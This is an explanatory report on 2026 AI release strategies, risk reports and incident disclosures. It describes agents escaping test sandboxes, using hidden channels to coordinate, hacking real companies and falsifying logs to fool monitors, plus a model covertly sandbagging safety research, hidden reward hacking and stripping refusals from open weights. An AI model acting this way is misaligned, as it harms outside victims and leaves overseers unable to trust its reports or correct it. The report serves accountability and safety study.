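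*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the GPT-2 release with Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, and says that promoting safety worries while withholding access is a tactic from OpenAI's early days. Whether the warnings were accurate is a separate question from whether the staged release worked. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size and made each version available to everyone, whereas Anthropic gave the full Mythos Preview to a few chosen organisations, which could immediately use it to work on the problem the model had created.

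This arrangement was called Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners included Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Fortune (2026) reported that they could scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

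Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The difficult part was now confirming each flaw, telling whoever maintained the software, and writing and distributing a repair. Finding flaws before attackers do protects nobody until the repairs are in place, and a long list of unrepaired flaws is a tempting target for theft.

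Some security professionals thought the programme far too small. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of Zero Networks said that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle". Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Seven days later it released Fable 5 and said the safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from restricting the model to selling a public version, which took less than three months.

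The two statements conflict less than they seem to. On 2 June, Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it launched Fable by largely giving up on precision, which was reasonable for the many customers who never ask about hacking or biology. Still, Anthropic did not say what had changed in that week, and Boehm thought the launch was partly a response to competition.

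### The case for learning from use

OpenAI argues for releasing models early and often, a practice it calls iterative deployment. In a passage preserved in ConductAtlas' *Iterative Deployment as Safety Methodology*, it says that releasing models incrementally lets it "learn from real-world use" and make improvements before more powerful models come out. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, the surprises from real use should be small. OpenAI has also argued that gradual releases give schools, employers and lawmakers time to adapt, which they wouldn't have if a company worked in secret for years and then released something very powerful.

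Fable's history gives this argument some support. Complaints showed Anthropic which harmless requests its filters were blocking, and Amazon's researchers found a flaw that Anthropic could then fix.

The obvious objection to this approach is that it puts users at risk. ConductAtlas points out that users become part of how OpenAI finds safety problems, and that the passage gives no standard for how safe a model must be before its first release. Customers can at least stop using a product, but the risk extends to non-customers too, such as a hospital whose systems an attacker breaks into with a model's help.

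Learning from use also comes too late for irreversible harms, and some harms take longer to appear than the gap between releases. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. If a model gradually made its users worse at their jobs, the company would have sold its successors before anyone could measure the effect. Iterative deployment works only if the steps are small and the company waits long enough to learn from each one, and competition makes both harder.

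### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could not have withdrawn Fable if it had published the weights, because anyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete working copy. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The files total 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Forkast notes that people can copy them to other sites and run them on machines with no outside connection. Moonshot can delete its own copy or change the licence, but it cannot switch off the other copies, filter requests to them, check who is using them or see how they are used.

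Refusal training does travel with the weights, but it doesn't last. Anyone with the right skills can train the model further on examples of compliance, or find the internal pattern that produces refusals and suppress it. People then share the altered versions, often called "abliterated" models, with users who lack those skills. With K3 an attacker might not have needed to bother. A joint British and American assessment before the release found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*

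K3's limited ability offered more protection than its safeguards did. NIST, which houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100. Such protection is temporary. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The Decoder reported that the institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

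Moonshot tried to remove some of the hacking ability from its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by taking cyberattack material out of the training data. It released the model on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 per cent on one hacking test, down from 90.5 per cent before the change. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

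The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (9.5 points out of 57.5), a real sacrifice for a company that competes on such scores. Removing data is also a better safeguard for open weights, because users can't unlock a skill the model never learned. But most of the skill survived. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, no developer can remove the hacking ability without damaging the general one. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Removing data probably works better for rare, specialised knowledge, such as how to modify a particular virus, than for a skill that grows out of ordinary programming.

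| Release | Who could use the model | Main protection | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Everyone, one size at a time | Delay | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Choice of partners | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Everyone | Filters and monitoring | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Approved organisations | Vetting, lighter filters and monitoring | Yes |
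| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Anyone with enough computing power | Material removed from training | No, since the weights came out |

Publishing weights lets researchers study the model directly and lets a hospital keep its patients' data on its own machines. It also means no government order can cut users off overnight, as happened to Fable's customers in June. But a developer can't repair its mistakes after publication, so it has to settle the safety question first. Its tests should include versions of the model that skilled people have stripped of refusals and retrained for the harmful task, since attackers will be able to make those versions too. Offering the model through the company's own service first, as Moonshot did for twelve days, gives the developer some time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. Twelve days is a short time, though, and the American and British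 testers who examined K3 published their preliminary findings only days before its weights came out.

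## Writing system cards and risk reports

A system card covers one model, while a risk report covers all of a company's models and must include a conclusion about how much danger they pose together.

### What each document is for

A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards, as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does, and compares the model with the company's capability thresholds. For example, R&D World reports that Anthropic noted in its card for Fable 5.1 that the model might make it easier for someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon.

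Staff have to finish a system card in time for a launch, and the card describes only the model being launched. Five cards in a row could each describe a small increase in risk without any of them giving the total. Cards also leave out models that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic tried a broader format in a pilot report on the risk from its models in early summer 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It removed some passages from the public version but showed them to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR disagreed on some details but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by one of the pilot's writers.

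The first full edition was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April with a separate analysis of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later the company issued corrections. One corrected a single phrase to clarify that testers had attacked a key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Readers of the original alone could have trusted the monitoring more than the testing justified.

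### Anthropic's rules for a risk report

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic may mention later events but does not promise to mention all of them. It introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that staff would not have to work in last-minute changes. It says it holds risk reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than its system cards.

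The next report came out on 14 August, the full 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July. It did not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released soon after the coverage date.

A report must cover every model on public sale and any internal model that Anthropic has decided could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. The public learned from the August report of "Model 2", which is more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic uses only in-house (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The rule for internal models does not mention weapons, so a model that was much better at biology but no riskier in other ways could stay out of the reports for as long as Anthropic kept it internal.

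The authors then have to assess each threat, give an overall rating and explain whether the benefits of the company's work justify the risk. They must rate the risk that remains after safeguards in absolute terms, so if it is significant, they have to say so even when rivals' models pose much the same danger.

Each report must also describe noteworthy cases since the last one in which the company's protections lapsed or changed, goals it missed, and decisions to start using risky internal models between reports, including whether those decisions still look reasonable. This is probably the most useful rule for outsiders, because they can compare each report with the previous one. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one report, it commits to keeping it or recording the change.

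Anthropic may redact material for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if people who see only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Such a report requires an outside review only if it also covers a model past the automated-research threshold. For models below that threshold, Anthropic's rules allow it to publish a report that outsiders could not meaningfully assess, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

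In July the company also narrowed the group that must receive the unredacted text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. This means fewer people can notice when a redaction hides something important.

Redactions can leave readers knowing that some safeguards have weaknesses but not which ones. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect the model's weights, such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers therefore can't tell which controls to discount.

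### The August 2026 Risk Report

The August report runs to 186 pages and rates four threats.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low | Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a British government test |
| Automated research | Very low, by METR's account | Low | The models came close to the top of Anthropic's best tests |
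| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, which Anthropic later corrected to low | Low | Anthropic found a gap in its filters |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change of level |

Accounts differ on whether the risk rating for automated research rose. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the February rating as very low and disputes that the evidence supported it. The security blogger treats August's "low" as the same level, held with less confidence. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the February text after the review, so METR and the blogger may have used different versions of it.

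Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of an event after the coverage date. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards, and the model acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain of them. The company deserves some credit, since it could have waited for the transcripts.

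The meaning of the new rating is harder to pin down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz could not find a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and he leaned towards "medium" himself. Readers can compare Anthropic's labels across reports, but they cannot tell how much danger the company would still call "low".

Anthropic discovered that for eleven months its biological filters had not covered the contractors who score its models' answers, and it decided that February's rating for known weapons should have been low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated this as more serious than the misalignment rating that led most of the coverage. The correction shows the value of making authors review their earlier ratings, but readers had already relied on a wrong one for about six months.

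The report has no chapter on cyberattacks and gives them no rating, because they are not among the threats in Anthropic's policy. Yet the security blogger found that they had caused more of the changes in the report than anything else had, and that one of those changes was the rise in the misalignment rating. A hospital could not learn from the 186 pages how much danger Mythos 5 posed overall as a hacking tool.

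### The argument about misalignment

In the misalignment chapter, Anthropic lists eight ways a model could help cause a catastrophe, including doing deliberately poor safety research, planting flaws in code or training data to benefit later models, and copying its own weights out of the company. Anthropic then divides the risk among faults it knows about, unknown faults that would affect the model's behaviour in most situations, and unknown faults that would appear only in particular situations. For each group, it considers how likely the fault is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm the company's defences would fail to stop. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm.

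Mowshowitz points out that this sum is true by definition. The difficulty is in the estimates, most of which depend on Anthropic's claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round the company's checks for misbehaviour. If the claim is right, finding no signs of a dangerous fault is good evidence that there isn't one. But a model with strong covert capabilities could hide such a fault, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would also fail if this one did.

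Anthropic bases the claim on tests in which its models did poorly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. A model that recognised those tests could have done poorly on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice as much as it assumes, because it missed attacks on real websites during its own tests until it went back through the records.

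Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic counts only intentional harm by a model and leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. This objection would hold even if every estimate were right. A "low" rating for misalignment is therefore not an estimate of the chance that Claude will cause a serious accident. He thinks most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in was a by-product of models pursuing other goals, which seems a fair reading of that episode.

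### Numbers for new biological weapons

Anthropic estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance that any one threat actor tries to make a newly designed biological weapon, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19. If someone succeeds, it estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that they use the weapon or let it escape.

The highest figures give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per decade for each actor. For ten such actors, the total is about 1 in 50. The lowest figures give 1 in 20,000 for the same ten, which is 400 times lower. Anthropic discusses this same range and regards 1 in 50 as a high estimate. Mowshowitz thinks it may be too low, partly because of the history of accidental releases. He is also suspicious of arguments that rely on a chain of unlikely steps, especially when the chain has only three.

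Even a small probability can imply a large expected loss. Anthropic estimates that a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could amount to hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A chance of one in 50 per decade is about 0.2 per cent a year. Anthropic expects a new pathogen of this sort to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, so the expected loss would be about twice as large (0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1). These figures describe the threat in general, not the loss Anthropic attributes to Claude, because it considers its models' abilities and its filters separately.

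### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Anthropic concluded that its work does more good than harm. As benefits, it listed Project Glasswing, its safety research, its support for some AI legislation and its openness about its own models. It also conceded that it speeds up other developers, who train their models on Claude's answers, use Claude in their research and attract investors by pointing to what Anthropic has shown to be possible.

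Mowshowitz saw merit in several of the benefits but thought Anthropic could not judge the balance objectively. He is surely right, since no company is likely to publish a report concluding that it should close. The list is still useful because critics can dispute each item on it.

### Tracing one claim

A safety claim is easier to judge once a reader knows exactly what the company is claiming, what evidence supports the claim, how much of that evidence is public, and what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic's claim about automated research is a good example to work through because the company specified those results.

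Anthropic's claim was that its models could not "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", and that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. Because of the words "fully" and "entire", the first part would still be true if a model could replace every junior researcher or do nine-tenths of everybody's work.

According to METR's review, Anthropic's case in February that its models were not a serious danger here rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on unpublished evidence. By August, Anthropic had a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent of them, Mythos Preview on 54.8 per cent and Mythos 5 on 50.3 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

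This is better evidence than a survey, but the score is easy to misread. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so Model 2 could probably diagnose more than 62.8 per cent of the full set. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, and a model might do it well without being able to choose what to study next. Outsiders cannot repeat the test, because both the problems and the model are internal to Anthropic.

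The public got less information about the second part of the claim. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that this made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. METR's figure of 1.97 came from private data.

| | Models cannot replace the research staff | Progress has not doubled |
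|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | CoBench scores | A chart of benchmark scores and Anthropic's own estimate |
| Not public | The problems, and Model 2 itself | The figures behind the factor of 1.97 |
| Result that would change the conclusion | About 85 per cent | A factor of 2, if AI plausibly caused much of it |
| Distance from that result | About 22 percentage points | 0.03 |

The public report showed readers the measure on which Anthropic had plenty of room, but not how little room it had on the other. Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than before hinted at this. But "not yet double" could mean a factor of 1.3 or 1.97, and readers would react very differently to the two.

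Anthropic also withheld much of the evidence in METR's November study of the speed-up, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This is a decent argument for hiding which techniques work but a weak one for hiding a single ratio, and Anthropic soon began to publish similar estimates itself. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports estimates of 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model.

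Later evidence partly tests the August claim. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November study found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is so wide that the company could have been comfortably below the threshold or well past it. A cautious reader in August should have treated the question as unsettled.

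The claim about replacing researchers has held up, but Claude's share of the research has grown quickly. In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August Claude was completing most of the task from a general instruction, under human oversight, in 26 per cent of the work measured, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work, so "cannot fully substitute" was true in both months. When a company says a model cannot yet do something, readers should look for a measure of how quickly that is changing.

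The misalignment rating is much harder to trace in this way. Anthropic named no test score or event that would move it from low to medium, and the company raised the rating in August even though it thought its arguments still probably supported the old rating. It may be impossible to do better when the danger is a fault that nobody has seen. But readers who disagree with the rating and employees who want to argue for a higher one have nothing definite to cite.

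### Scores for disclosure

Few people will trace claims through 186 pages, so several groups publish scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall may be because the index added some harder questions and several companies. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the leading American labs scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

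*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers agents, which are products that let a model act on a computer or a website, and draws on public information and correspondence with developers. Only 4 of the 30 agents had their own system cards, and for 25 the developers published no results from internal safety tests. A good card for the underlying model does not fill this gap, because an agent adds tools and permissions. A model that is harmless in a chat window can delete files once it has access to them. The developers may have run tests that they did not publish, so these figures do not show how much testing they did.

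The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, for which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. The grades cover matters such as risk assessment, governance and planning for the most extreme dangers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The panel relies largely on public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a careful company that said little would still get poor marks.

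A close reading of a single card can reveal things that a score does not. In its analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Simula picked out two weaknesses that Anthropic had disclosed, the covert safeguard and the poorer resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic would earn credit on a transparency index for publishing them, but a customer deciding whether to let Mythos 5 read unfamiliar web pages should count the second weakness against the model.

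Disclosure and safety can therefore move in opposite directions. The August report left Mowshowitz thinking somewhat better of Anthropic, because it had volunteered embarrassing failures, but slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. A transparency index would record only the first change. It would also rank IBM, whose models are not among the most capable, above every frontier lab. That ranking is reasonable for transparency but is almost no help in judging danger.

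Scores also encourage companies to answer more of an index's questions, even with unimportant facts. A company can raise its score by publishing facts it has little reason to hide, such as the languages its model supports, while withholding a ratio just under a threshold. Readers can learn more from an index by checking which answers a company has stopped giving since the previous edition, because the company must once have thought those safe to publish.

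## Disclosing incidents and unwelcome findings

A company publishes system cards and risk reports on its own schedule, but an incident can force it to explain something it would rather not discuss. The people affected need to protect themselves, other developers need to check whether they have the same fault, and everyone else needs to decide how far to trust the company's earlier assurances. A useful disclosure therefore covers what happened, whom it affected, who found it and when, what caused it, what the company has fixed and what it still does not know. American companies mostly choose how much of this to publish. Platformer pointed out that nobody required OpenAI to release as much detail as it did about its models' attack on Hugging Face.

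### What the models did

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through one particular flaw. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of source code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for a security monitoring tool.

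Anthropic described three similar cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public library that most Python programmers install packages from. Fifteen systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security firm's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it identified them as real. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to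 abandon its task.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed internet access in its July test to see what a capable attacker could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

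That summer, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. That fact alone is enough to prompt other developers to search their records, but they would need to know the cause to know where to look.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during the test | Blocked, but the models found a way out | Meant to be blocked, but open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
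| First sign that staff noticed | Late May | 23 July | 28 July |
| Began telling those affected | 20 July | 27 July | Before publication |
| Told the public | 21 July | 30 July, and September for the fourth case | 4 August |

### Who noticed, and when

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true but incomplete. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was at risk. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own models were the likely attackers.

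OpenAI had also missed earlier signs, which it disclosed in August. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led the staff on call to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the improvised message board, but the staff advised against stopping the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the main break-in at Hugging Face. The leaders handling the July alarm did not know about the message board.

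These dates are the most valuable part of OpenAI's disclosure. They show that the company had enough information to prevent the attack, but the information never reached the people who needed it. A reader of the July announcement would have thought the main problem was a clever model and an unknown software flaw. OpenAI may not have pieced the history together by then, and it deserves credit for publishing it five weeks later. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company said it was still reviewing why its staff had responded as they did.

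Anthropic started searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified three cases by the next day. The two affected companies it managed to reach before publishing had noticed nothing, so the incidents would probably have stayed secret if Anthropic had not searched.

Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case. The company discovered the gap while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR began work, and found the case only in August. It then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious.

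AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alarm, but the models had been acting against real targets since 25 July. The alarm came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

### Whom the incidents affected

Companies tend to add victims and details after they first disclose an incident. In its first announcement, OpenAI named only Hugging Face. A week later it added four accounts on four other services, and in August it described how an agent had taken over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. In July, Anthropic mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database in the Opus 4.7 case, and in September it added that the model had deleted records.

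Corrections like these are a reason to trust a company more if readers can see them. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that silently changing the claims would be the failure, because a dated correction preserves a record of what the company knew at each stage. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its original announcement.

Anthropic identified its first three cases on a Friday and began notifying the companies the following Monday. A firm whose passwords had leaked would surely have preferred to hear on Friday, even if Anthropic could not yet explain much. Anthropic kept the companies' names private, which protects them from embarrassment and from other attackers but leaves readers with only Anthropic's account. Hugging Face published its own account of the break-in, so anyone can compare the two.

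### Why the models did it

The early explanations were more favorable to the models than the later ones. In July, OpenAI said the agents had been so fixed on solving their test that they stole the answers. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reached a different conclusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

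About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 agents joined the attack. They recognised that it was out of bounds but thought it would help the group. Impossible tasks seem to have led to this behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The attack gained the agents nothing, since OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to fool.

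OpenAI and the investigators appear to disagree about whether agents succeeded in falsifying records. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined, in which agents had made the record differ from what had happened. All of these changes were small, obvious trials. The two findings could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. This needs to be settled because monitoring is one of OpenAI's main fixes, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the records it uses. The investigators could not raise the discrepancy in their report because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

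They also worked under tight limits. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report beyond the basic terms of the engagement. They stated that OpenAI had made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. There was too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI had investigated and whether its repairs would work. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, the subject on which OpenAI had most reason to be lenient with itself.

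Anthropic revised its explanation more openly. In July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed everything it attacked was part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

By then Anthropic had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had also been reassured that the research model stopped on its own, but when it reran that model, the attack continued in most runs.

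AISI's investigation took a similar course. In August, it could not say when Mythos 5 had understood that it was dealing with real people. In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that attacks were no less frequent when AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

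An early disclosure is therefore much better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it. Server logs record the model's actions, but working out its motives takes weeks of experiments, and the model's own explanation may be misleading. Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis, but it could have published just as quickly and left the question of motive open.

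### Repairs and what remains unknown

Outsiders can't easily judge a company's fixes unless the company tests them against the incident. Anthropic did this and published mixed results. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But one of its new systems for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

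Anthropic also built a test that resembles the faulty exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models always stated first that they thought the setting was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means. The company searched its training for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one.

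Apart from pausing training and expanding its monitoring, OpenAI's most relevant fix is a set of rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may stop a run. The rules address what went wrong on 27 June. The company was still writing them in August, so a later disclosure should show whether staff have used them.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI, which exists to find dangers like this one, admitted that it had once judged the risk in its own procedures acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

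### Faults that nobody outside would have found

Hugging Face would have discovered its break-in no matter what OpenAI did. But other faults have no victim to report them, so the public learns of them only if the company looks for them and publishes what it finds.

When Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological filters for contractors, it also corrected its earlier risk rating, so readers could see which of its assurances had been wrong. The number of chats affected is less informative because it doesn't show whether anyone obtained dangerous help. A company that wants people to notice such a lapse should probably announce it separately, not only in a long risk report.

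OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, describes a test in which OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version. Safety researchers were therefore getting less finished work from the model, and its output did not disclose the shortfall.

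GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no such gap. Astra's gap was associated with ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

An OpenAI employee raised this worry publicly when Astra came out, two months before the company published its measurements. Few outsiders would have thought to compare the two kinds of task, but now that OpenAI has described the comparison, anyone with access to Astra can try something similar. This makes the finding easier to check than most of what labs disclose about themselves.

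In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported a mistake in its training. In one run, it accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

A manager who saw only the 61 per cent fall would have thought the training had worked. Google also published the second figure, and warned that punishing what a model writes can teach it to write less about what it does. The warning applies to every company that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic had disclosed a related error in April. Software scoring Claude Mythos Preview had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. Google's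 figures are a reason to take that error more seriously, although having access to the reasoning is not the same as penalising it.

### The penalty for candour

Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year. One searches its records, finds eight and publishes them. The other doesn't search and learns of only one, from a victim's complaint. The public sees more incidents at the first company, even though only that company can fix most of its faults.

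The summer's coverage suggests that disclosure does carry this penalty. The Record wrote that the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic had rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* lists an earlier headline on Anthropic's disclosure that included the question "Real worry or marketing?" Developers that announced nothing avoided both kinds of attention, though METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

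Readers have some reason to suspect that a lab's incident report is marketing, since a story about a model that can break into anything also advertises the model. One way to judge is to look for details that embarrass the managers and don't help sell the product. An advertiser would be unlikely to mention that staff saw an alarm and let the test continue, or that the model's excuses got past a new monitor.

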